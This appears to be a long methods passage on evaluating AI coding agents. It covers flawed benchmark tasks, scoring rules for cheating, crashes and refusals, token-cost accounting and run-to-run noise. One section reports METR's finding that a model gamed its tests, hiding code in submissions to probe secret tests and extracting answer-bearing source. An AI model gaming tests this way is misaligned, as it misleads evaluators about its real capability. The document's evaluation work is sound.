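Fair removal is harder when a task runs normally but its tests are wrong, because evaluators tend to look for such tasks among the failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix without that function fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

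The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but the audit can't give the true share because it didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Tests that reject correct solutions are probably rarer among those, since o3 solved them consistently. But an audit of failures is likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because those solutions are counted as successes.

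OpenAI's later audit of a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, does estimate the share of all tasks that are broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A further review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. This audit also looked for tests that were too weak. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the main fault that engineers named most often. Both totals omit any broken tasks that the filter missed.

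Dropping the 82 flawed tasks from SWE-bench Verified would itself select on outcomes, because they are all tasks that o3 often failed. Suppose A solved 5 of them, B solved 20, and each solved 305 of the other 418 tasks. B leads by 15 tasks on the full benchmark, but the two systems tie at 73.0% when the flawed tasks are dropped.

Whether that is the better comparison depends on how B solved its 20. B's model may have memorised the fixes during training, in which case dropping the tasks removes an unfair advantage. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. If B instead worked out the unstated requirements from the project's code, dropping the tasks removes real successes.

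The choice of tasks affects even the best published scores. If Claude Opus 5 attempted all 500 tasks on Vals AI's SWE-bench leaderboard, its score of 97.0% means it failed 15, so it solved at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. An evaluator who suspects memorisation should report the score with and without the flawed tasks.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

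Evaluators also have to decide which attempts count, and in one case this decision changed the result more than 20-fold. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model solves half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

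| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule for scoring cheating makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four attempts in which it cheats. Counting those four as failures gives a success rate of 30%, which is correct only if the model would have failed all four without cheating. Counting them as successes gives 70%, which assumes it would have succeeded in all four. Discarding them gives 50%, which assumes it would have succeeded as often as in its honest attempts. This last assumption is doubtful, because a model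 may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck.

METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. The result depends too heavily on which attempts METR detected as cheating and how it treated them. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. There were few long tasks to begin with. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The value above 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

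METR instead relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. To measure this directly, METR would have to fix the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

### Crashes, timeouts and refusals

An evaluator can safely discard an attempt only if the reason for discarding it is unrelated to both the system and the difficulty of the task. Timeouts usually don't meet this condition. In the earlier example, discarding 23 tasks on which B had run out of time raised its score from 62% to 65%, so B benefited from exceeding the time limit.

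Systems can differ greatly in how often a limit stops their runs. In Nguyen's experiments, the time limit stopped 12.6% of a large model's runs on one set of tasks, but only 0.3% of a small model's runs on a different set of tasks with faster hardware. Discarding those runs would raise the large model's score by about a seventh and leave the small model's almost unchanged. Nguyen counts every run that a limit stops as unsolved, which is the right default. An exception is a run stopped because of a delay that the system didn't cause, such as an outage of the model's API.

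When an attempt crashes, the evaluator should check the log for the cause. If the evaluator's server lost power, the attempt contains no information about the system, and the evaluator should run it again. If the agent filled the memory or deleted a file it needed, the crash counts as a failure, provided the memory limit was reasonable. The evaluator should make this judgement without knowing which system produced the log, and should allow both systems the same number of reruns. Rerunning only the failed attempts, while keeping successes that had a similar fault, would give a system extra chances.

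How to count refusals depends on the claim being tested. In a comparison of products, a refusal is a failure because the customer's task remains unsolved. In a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, a refusal doesn't show whether it can, so counting it as a failure could make the model seem less capable than it is. Researchers who test agents' resistance to attack must similarly decide whether an attack still counts as successful when the agent also refuses. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) found in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* that the measured effect of renaming a tool depended on this choice.

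### Rules to fix before the first run

The evaluator should write these rules down before seeing any result of the main evaluation:

1. Choose the tasks by a random draw or by properties known in advance, and save the list.
2. Exclude a task only if it fails a check that involves no agent, such as running the reference solution several times. Apply the same exclusions to every system.
3. Count attempts that reach a limit as failures.
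4. Define which crashes come from outside the system and how often to rerun them. State what happens to an attempt that crashes every time.
5. Define cheating, and have someone who doesn't know the system's identity judge the suspicious attempts. Counting them as failures is a sensible main rule, because the system did not solve the task as set.
6. Decide how to count refusals, according to the claim.
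7. List the other defensible rules, and calculate the result under each of them.

If a problem appears that no rule covers, the evaluator can add a rule, but should disclose it and also report the result without it. Secondary measures, such as cost measured only on solved tasks, need the same care.

The last rule produces a sensitivity table. In this invented example, A's 310 accepted solutions include 2 that involved cheating, and B's 325 include 12. Faults outside the systems crashed 20 of A's attempts and 4 of B's. Sixteen tasks are unreliable. Without cheating, A solved 6 of them and B solved 9.

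| Rule | System A | System B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every accepted solution | 310/500 = 62.0% | 325/500 = 65.0% | +3.0 |
| Count cheating as failure | 308/500 = 61.6% | 313/500 = 62.6% | +1.0 |
| Discard cheating attempts | 308/498 = 61.8% | 313/488 = 64.1% | +2.3 |
| Count cheating as failure, exclude unreliable tasks | 302/484 = 62.4% | 304/484 = 62.8% | +0.4 |
| Count cheating as failure, discard outside crashes | 308/480 = 64.2% | 313/496 = 63.1% | -1.1 |

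B leads under four of the rules and A under the fifth, so the evaluators can't yet claim that B is better. Zhao's analysis is a real example of a result that depends on the rule. In METR's newer data, the main analysis found signs of a rising risk of failure for nine of ten leading models. The number stayed at nine when Zhao kept the runs with fatal errors, but fell to zero when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times came from people actually doing them.

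A sensitivity table also shows which extra data would help most. The order of A and B depends on the 24 crashed attempts, and rerunning them takes little work compared with the 1,000 attempts already made. With cheating counted as failure, A would reach 64.0% if it solved 12 of its 20 crashed attempts, which is close to its usual rate. B could reach at most 63.4%, even if it solved all 4 of its own.

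## Compare cost and speed without counting only successes

Which attempts count also affects comparisons of cost and speed. Evaluators often report the average tokens, steps or minutes that a system used on the tasks it solved. This average omits failed attempts, which also cost money, and it covers different tasks for each system. A stronger system solves more of the hard tasks, which usually take more work, so it can look more expensive than a weaker one.

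The effect can be large because tasks differ so much in cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive of 500 coding problems took about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest.

### One pair of systems, four answers

Suppose agents A and B each attempt every task once in a benchmark of 60 easy and 40 hard tasks. A solves each easy task with 10,000 tokens and fails each hard one after 60,000. B solves each easy task with 8,000 tokens and 30 of the hard ones with 50,000 each, and fails the other 10 after 60,000 each. In total, A uses 3,000,000 tokens and solves 60 tasks, while B uses 2,580,000 and solves 90.

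| Measure | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the system's own successes | 10,000 | 22,000 | How many tokens did a successful attempt take? |
| Average over the 60 tasks both solved | 10,000 | 8,000 | Which system is cheaper on tasks that both can do? |
| Average over all attempts | 30,000 | 25,800 | What does it cost to try a task from this mix? |
| All tokens divided by solved tasks | 50,000 | 28,667 | What does a solved task cost, including the failures? |

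B never used more tokens than A on any task. But when each agent's average covers only the tasks it solved, A appears to use less than half as many tokens as B, only because B's average includes 30 hard tasks that A failed.

Comparing only the tasks that both systems solved removes this difference in difficulty, and the result is useful to a company that only has routine work. But these tasks are also selected by outcome. Suppose a system C solves the same 60 easy tasks with 8,000 tokens each, but spends 200,000 on each hard task before failing. C appears to use fewer tokens than A on the shared tasks, although it uses 8,480,000 in total against A's 3,000,000.

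Chance affects the shared set too. If A solves a task only half the time, the task enters the set only when A's attempt succeeds, and successful attempts may be unusually short. The set also depends on the pair of systems, so B's cost on the tasks it shares with A can't be compared with its cost on the tasks it shares with another system.

Dividing the tokens from all attempts by the number of solved tasks accounts for failures. The result equals the average tokens per attempt divided by the pass rate, which for A is 30,000/0.60, or 50,000. But an agent can improve this figure by giving up early. If A stopped after 1,000 tokens on each hard task, it would use only 10,667 tokens per solved task, far fewer than B, but it would still solve 30 fewer tasks than B. B would then use about 64,667 extra tokens for each additional task it solved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a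 solved task, so a comparison should report the pass rate alongside the tokens per solved task.

### An efficiency score that leaves out failures

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web. To measure efficiency, they compared the number of steps an agent took with the number a human annotator needed:

efficiency score = average of (agent's steps / human's steps) over the tasks the agent solved

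A lower score is better. Dividing by the human's steps partly corrects for hard tasks being longer, but the score still ignores failures. OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human on the tasks it solved, while the other agents took about as many as the human, so Operator looks wasteful on this score.

However, Operator solved 61.3% of the tasks and Browser Use only 30.0%, and both took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on solved ones. If a failed attempt takes exactly twice as many steps as a successful one, counting failures multiplies the steps per solved task by about 2.3 for Operator and 5.7 for Browser Use. Browser Use's factor is 2.5 times Operator's, so counting failures could remove most of its apparent advantage. This calculation is rough because the two agents solved different tasks.

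Failed attempts also cost more in other studies. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested coding agents on bugs that require changes in several places, they cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. A likely reason is that agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take longer anyway. But in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues gave every system the same series of six operations on a code repository, and the median failed attempt still used about twice as many input tokens as the median successful one. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models and harnesses that failed and those that succeeded.

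Alier Forment and colleagues nevertheless calculate cost only from attempts that completed the task. They argue that a failed attempt delivers nothing, so its cost per unit of work is unbounded, and that averaging it with a success describes neither. Their choice is defensible because they state the rule and report the completion rate and the cost of failures separately. They compared attempts that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, with attempts that used only a command line. In each group, 3 of 19 attempts failed, but failures accounted for 12.9% of the spending in the MCP group and 2.2% in the other, a difference that the cost of successful attempts alone would not show.

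Their objection doesn't apply to the total cost per solved task, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. That figure is undefined only when a system solves no tasks.

### Three ways to divide the same costs

*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports several measures side by side in a study of "skills", written guides that an agent can consult during a task. GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness worked without a skill, with a skill in a single file, or with the same content split into a short main file and supporting files. Each condition had 410 attempts, five at each of 82 tasks.

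| Measure | No skill | Single file | Split files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 119 | 172 | 189 |
| Minutes per attempt | 8.64 | 8.42 | 8.19 |
| Minutes per successful attempt | 6.80 | 7.40 | 6.30 |
| Total minutes per success | 29.76 | 20.07 | 17.76 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.60 | $0.54 | $0.61 |
| Cost per successful attempt | $0.53 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total cost per success | $2.05 | $1.28 | $1.31 |

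When failed attempts are included, the agent took almost 10 minutes more per success without a skill than with the single-file skill, because it succeeded less often. Looking only at successful attempts would reverse the comparison, since those were faster on average without a skill. A plausible explanation is that the single-file skill helped the agent solve some longer tasks, which raised the average time of its successful attempts.

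The choice of measure also matters when comparing the two versions of the skill. The split version costs about 13% more per attempt than the single-file version, but the same when only successful attempts are counted. Its total cost divided by its number of successes is 2% higher, because its higher pass rate offsets most of the extra cost. The difference in pass rate is 4.1 points, with a 95% interval of about ±6.0 points, so it's unclear which version costs less per success.

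### Does one harness use 40 times as many tokens?

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* includes failed attempts in its main measure of token use. For each combination of harness and model, it adds up the tokens from all 50 attempts and divides by the number of solved tasks. Although pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

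The last column of this table isn't in the paper. It is the tokens per solved task times the number of solved tasks, divided by the total number of turns.

| Harness and model | Tokens per solved task | Average turns | Implied tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 28,142 | 18.0 | about 750 |
| Goose, MiniMax M2.5 | 36,950 | 25.3 | about 560 |
| OpenHands-SDK, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 841,201 | 26.0 | about 16,200 |
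| OpenHands-SDK, MiniMax M2.5 | 843,286 | 24.2 | about 16,000 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1,147,740 | 21.7 | about 26,400 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax M2.5 | 1,546,977 | 27.5 | about 25,900 |

The figures for Goose are surprisingly low. A harness normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history every turn, and Goose's input also includes a listing of the project's files. It is hard to see how all this would fit into 750 tokens, roughly 500 to 600 words.

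Different methods of counting tokens may explain part of the gap. The paper took a single total from Goose, without separate figures for input and output. Goose's API documentation describes two such totals, one for the current turn and one for the whole session. In its example, the totals are 225 and 2,300 tokens. The paper doesn't specify which total it used.

With Qwen, Goose's figures come to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, a plausible size for one request late in an attempt. If the paper used the current-turn total and the requests grew steadily over the 18 turns, the true total would be at least nine times as high, and the gap between Goose and OpenCode would be less than fivefold. This is only a hypothesis, but anyone with the raw logs could check it.

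The token counts for the other two harnesses could also be too high. The paper adds their prompt, output and cached tokens. Cached tokens are repeated input that the provider recognises from an earlier request. If the prompt count already includes cached tokens, the sum counts them twice.

The paper names "harness-specific token accounting" as one likely cause of the gap and lists Goose's missing breakdown as a limitation. It still maintains that the 40-fold ratio is unaffected because Goose reports totals, but that holds only if Goose's totals cover the same tokens as the other harnesses' totals. The paper's 95% intervals are 21,000 to 40,000 tokens per solved task for Goose with Qwen and 733,000 to 1.84 million for OpenCode. These intervals reflect which tasks were sampled and would not reveal a counting error.

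Idle turns, in which the agent neither edits a file nor runs a new command, could explain only a small part of the 40-fold gap. OpenCode averaged about two per task, out of more than 20 turns, and Goose averaged 0.2 to 0.3.

The difference between the paper's two counts of solved tasks matters even less. For Goose with MiniMax, the counts are 19 and 17, possibly because the failure breakdown checks for software errors before checking whether an attempt solved the task. Using 17 instead of 19 would raise Goose's cost per solved task by about 12%.

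Large differences in token use between harnesses are still credible. Alier Forment and colleagues sent nearly all model requests through one proxy server, which counted tokens the same way for every harness. Across seven harnesses, the median successful attempt used between 14,660 and 288,808 input tokens, with OpenCode at 131,649. They didn't test Goose, so their results support a large harness effect in general, but not the 40-fold figure.

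### Count cached tokens separately

A token total that mixes cached and new input is a poor guide to cost, because providers usually charge less for cached tokens. In Alier Forment and colleagues' command-line tests, the median share of input billed at the cached rate ranged from 77% to 98% across harnesses.

Chen and colleagues calculated costs at $2.50 per million new input tokens, $0.25 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At these prices, an attempt with a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs $2.65 if no input is cached, but about $0.63 if 90% of it is. Two systems that use the same number of tokens can therefore differ about fourfold in cost.

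Reports also count tokens differently. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* includes cached tokens in the input count and reasoning tokens in the output count. *Beyond Accuracy* lists cache tokens separately and reports that Codex used 91,800 input tokens per bug, 115 times as many as Claude Code. That implies about 800 for Claude Code, which is too few for an agent that reads code and resends its history, so most of its input was probably in the cache columns.

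Some usage may be missing. A harness can start subagents that make their own calls to the model, and leaving out those calls makes the harness look cheaper than it is. OpenAI warns that missing usage data doesn't mean zero usage, so an evaluator should look for attempts with no recorded tokens before calculating an average.

### The price of additional successes

A system that can retry after a failure will solve more tasks, but usually at a higher cost per solved task. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, calculated this effect from four recorded attempts by GPT-5 in OpenHands at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Huang assumed that the agent starts over after each failure and stops as soon as a check confirms success.

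| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Total cost per solved task | Cost of each additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | – |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The tasks left after each attempt are harder on average, though the agent is no worse. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. After one attempt at each, hard tasks make up 90% of those unsolved. Huang proves that if every task had the same chance of success and every attempt cost the same, retrying would leave the cost per solved task unchanged.

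The last few successes cost much more than the average of $1.32. An extra attempt is worth paying for only if an additional solved task is worth more than the cost in the last column. A fourth attempt makes sense for a company that values a fixed bug at $50, but not for one that values it at $5. The calculation assumes that the company has a reliable test for whether a fix is correct, which is often not the case outside a benchmark.

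Comparing two systems at the same pass rate avoids crediting one for stopping early. *FC-SWE* (2026) did this to evaluate a new training method. It counted tokens over all 500 tasks, including the unsolved ones, and allowed up to 11 attempts at each. To solve at least half the tasks, the original model needed five attempts and 8.22 million tokens per task, while the newly trained one needed two attempts and 3.15 million. The paper counted three missing logs for the original model as zero, so that model's true token use was slightly higher.

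### Pass rate at a fixed budget

Evaluators can also fix the budget and compare how many tasks each system solves within it. Failures then need no special treatment, because an unsolved task simply doesn't count. In the invented example, the results depend on the token limit for each task:

| Token limit per task | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 90% |

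The same method works for speed. The share of tasks solved within 5, 15 and 60 minutes is more useful to someone waiting for a result than the average time of successful attempts. Times are comparable only if both systems run under similar conditions.

Using the same turn limit for every attempt can favour one side of a comparison. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared task descriptions of different lengths and at first stopped every attempt after 60 turns. Agents with sparse descriptions needed more turns, so the limit stopped them more often. The researchers repeated the 112 affected attempts with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 succeeded.

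### Which cost figures to report

A comparison of cost should include three results for each system:

1. The average cost per attempt, including failures. This helps a buyer estimate the bill for a batch of similar tasks.
2. The total cost per solved task, together with the pass rate. If the system solved nothing, the cost per solved task should be marked as undefined.
3. The pass rate at several fixed budgets, in money, tokens or minutes.

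A report can also include averages over successful attempts to explain how a system works, if it labels them clearly. It should list new input, cached input and output tokens in separate columns, with the prices and their date, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. To compare harnesses, it is best to count tokens at one shared point, as Alier Forment and colleagues did with their proxy.

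Each result also needs an interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) used with 40 tasks. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After 10,000 samples, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each task's cost and outcome must be drawn together, because expensive tasks are often the ones that fail.

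In the invented example, this gives intervals of roughly 37,000 to 70,000 tokens per solved task for A and 23,000 to 35,000 for B. If a system solves very few tasks, some samples may contain no successes, which leaves their tokens per solved task undefined. Huang reports no interval when this happens in any sample. Dropping only those samples would again select by outcome, and would make the system's token use look lower and more predictable than it is.

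## Repeat the runs and estimate the noise

An interval made by resampling tasks, like the one for tokens per solved task, reflects both chance in which tasks the benchmark contains and chance in how the attempts turned out. To separate the two, the evaluator has to run the same system on the same tasks more than once.

Run-to-run variance is how much the score varies when someone repeats an evaluation without changing anything. Between-task variance is how much the chance of success differs from one task to another. Between-task variance matters for any claim about fixing bugs in general, but an evaluator who only wants to know how a system does on SWE-bench Verified can ignore it.

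### Ten runs of each system

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest study of run-to-run variance in coding agents, collecting 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two harnesses, nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview. They tested each model in each harness at two temperatures, 0 and the developer's recommended setting, and ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks.

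The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
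| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0 had the widest range, scoring 60.6% in one run and 66.6% in another.

Some differences in the table are far too large to be due to chance. For example, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. One possible reason is that R2E-Gym stopped after 100 tool calls and nano-agent after 500.

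A single run could easily reverse other differences. In R2E-Gym at the recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by half a point. If the averages are the true pass rates, one run of each would put DeepSWE-preview ahead about 40% of the time. Systems A and B are further apart, at 62% and 65%. But if they were equally good and each had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, one run of each would still differ by at least 3 points about 16% of the time.

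### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

A model writes one token at a time. It scores every token it could write next, and the software picks one. At a temperature above 0, the choice is partly random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should always give the same output.

It doesn't, because the scores vary slightly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

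*LLM-42* (2026) explains why the order changes between runs. To save time, a server processes requests from several users in a batch, and its chips split up the sums differently depending on the batch size. The token scores for one user's request therefore depend on how busy the server is. The effect is usually harmless, but when the two best tokens have almost the same score, a change in the last digit can swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out.

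Engineers can prevent this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from Thinking Machines Lab whose results don't depend on the batch size. With a small Qwen model, the software produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeats but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. A later version by another team cut the loss to about 34%. Someone who uses a model through a company's API can't install such software. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) notes that runs can differ even with a perfectly repeatable model, because web pages change, databases get new entries and tools time out, none of which a random seed controls.

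Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's barely changed. Temperature 0 did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and harness. An evaluator should use the temperature that users will use and deal with the noise by repeating runs.

A tiny difference between runs can grow. In one of the Django tasks, the agent has to add an `__iter__` method to a class called `Paginator`, so that programs can loop over its pages directly. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of Qwen3-32B on this task in nano-agent at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were the same. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

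The model then searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, so its context differed from then on. In the first run, it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the task failed. In the second, it looked at more of the code, found the right place and solved the task. The wording at token 94 may not have decided the outcome by itself, because the runs could also have diverged later.

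Early splits like this are normal. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, half of the pairs of runs had split by token 5 at the recommended temperature and by token 56 at temperature 0. Longer attempts give these differences more room to grow, although the study didn't vary the length of the tasks.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator runs two systems *n* times each and compares their average scores. If single runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*).

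The evaluator decides to call a difference real if it is more than *z<sub>a</sub>* standard errors from zero. With *z<sub>a</sub>* = 1.96, two equal systems will produce a false alarm 5% of the time. But if the true difference *d* were exactly at this threshold, the measured difference would exceed it only half the time. To detect the difference 80% of the time, *d* has to be another *z<sub>b</sub>* = 0.84 standard errors higher:

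*d* = (*z<sub>a</sub>* + *z<sub>b</sub>*) *s* √(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of runs for each system:

*n* = 2(*z<sub>a</sub>* + *z<sub>b</sub>*)² *s*² / *d*²

With *s* = 1.5 and *d* = 2, this is 2 × 2.8² × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, so each system needs 9 runs. For a difference of 1 point, the result is 35.3, so each needs 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from the 60,000 attempts.

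| True difference | *s* = 0.7 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 points | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The small run counts are underestimates because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows *s*. An evaluator who has to estimate *s* from the same few runs would need five or six runs of A and B, not four, to detect a gap of 3 points.

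These counts are for repeat runs on the same tasks. Nine runs of each system can show that one beats the other by 2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but not that it would also win on 500 other tasks. Comparing the systems task by task can make better use of the same runs, as the next section explains.

Comparing agents on a single task takes even more repeats, because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents a program that predicts late flights and asked them to improve it. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences they observed between the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

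### Estimating the noise from two runs

The standard deviation of two or three scores is a very rough estimate of *s*. The results for individual tasks give a much better one. If a system solves task *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, that task adds *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) to the noise. The most a task can add is 0.25, if the system solves it half the time. Let *w* be the average of these values over *N* tasks. If the attempts are independent, then:

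*s* = √(*w* / *N*)

With two runs, *w* is half the share of tasks whose result changed. If the result changed on 112 of the 500 tasks between two runs of system A, *w* is 0.112 and *s* is √(0.112/500), or 1.5 points. This estimate is accurate to within about 10%, but it doesn't account for anything that affects many tasks in one run at once, such as a temporary problem with the model's API. The evaluator has to compare the scores of several runs made at different times to detect such effects.

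Much of the noise can come from only some of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 of them every time and failed one every time, so all the variation between runs came from the other 16.

By the same formula, smaller benchmarks are noisier. If *w* were the same as for system A, scores on a 50-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take almost 90 runs of each system. On the 60 tasks of *AgBench* (2026), three runs of the same configuration differed by up to 6 tasks, or 10 points. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts at each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). If *w* is about the same there, five runs of each system on the 89 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

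The maximum possible noise shrinks as scores approach 100%, because *w* can't be larger than the pass rate times the failure rate. For a system that solves 97% of 500 tasks, the standard deviation of its score is at most 0.8 points.

### When to add tasks instead of runs

A company that wants to know how well a system fixes bugs doesn't care about these particular 500 bugs. For this purpose the tasks are a sample, and another sample might have been easier or harder. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in the score:

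variance of the score = (*b* + *w*/*R*) / *N*

Here *b* is the between-task variance (the variance of the probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*), and *R* is the number of runs. Adding runs shrinks only the term with *w*, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

For a single attempt at a random task, *b* and *w* add up to the pass rate times the failure rate. For system A that is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. With *w* at 0.112, *b* is about 0.124. The 95% intervals for A's score are then:

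| Design | Attempts | These tasks only | Tasks in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run | 500 | ±2.9 points | ±4.3 points |
| 500 tasks, 4 runs | 2,000 | ±1.5 | ±3.4 |
| 500 tasks, 10 runs | 5,000 | ±0.9 | ±3.2 |
| 500 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 0 | ±3.1 |
| 2,000 tasks, 1 run | 2,000 | ±1.5 | ±2.1 |

After four runs of each task, more runs barely reduce the uncertainty in a claim about tasks in general. Using the same 2,000 attempts to run four times as many tasks, each a quarter as often, reduces it much more.

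Zhou and colleagues measured the split for 16 models on 99 programming problems from LeetCode, with five runs each. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. These models wrote one reply at a temperature of 0.3, without tools, so agents probably vary more from run to run. System A's interval could shrink by 28%, based on a *w* that comes from a typical standard deviation in the 60,000 attempts.

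The study also found that a common mistake in calculating intervals is to treat five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent attempts. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99.

If the tasks already exist, the evaluator should run every task once before repeating any. But writing and checking a new task can cost far more than another attempt. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs is:

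*R* = √(*w* × cost of a new task / (*b* × cost of an attempt))

If a new task costs $100 and an attempt costs $1, this comes to about 10 runs per task for system A. At the same prices, it would be about 5 for the LeetCode models, whose results varied less. Moderately more or fewer runs widen the interval only slightly. At least two runs per task are always worthwhile, because *b* and *w* can't be separated with one.

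### Intraclass correlation

Some papers summarise the split in one number, the intraclass correlation, which is *b*/(*b* + *w*). It is 1 if the system solves each task either every time or never, and 0 if every task has the same chance of success. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran models 64 times on GAIA and found values from 0.304 to 0.774.

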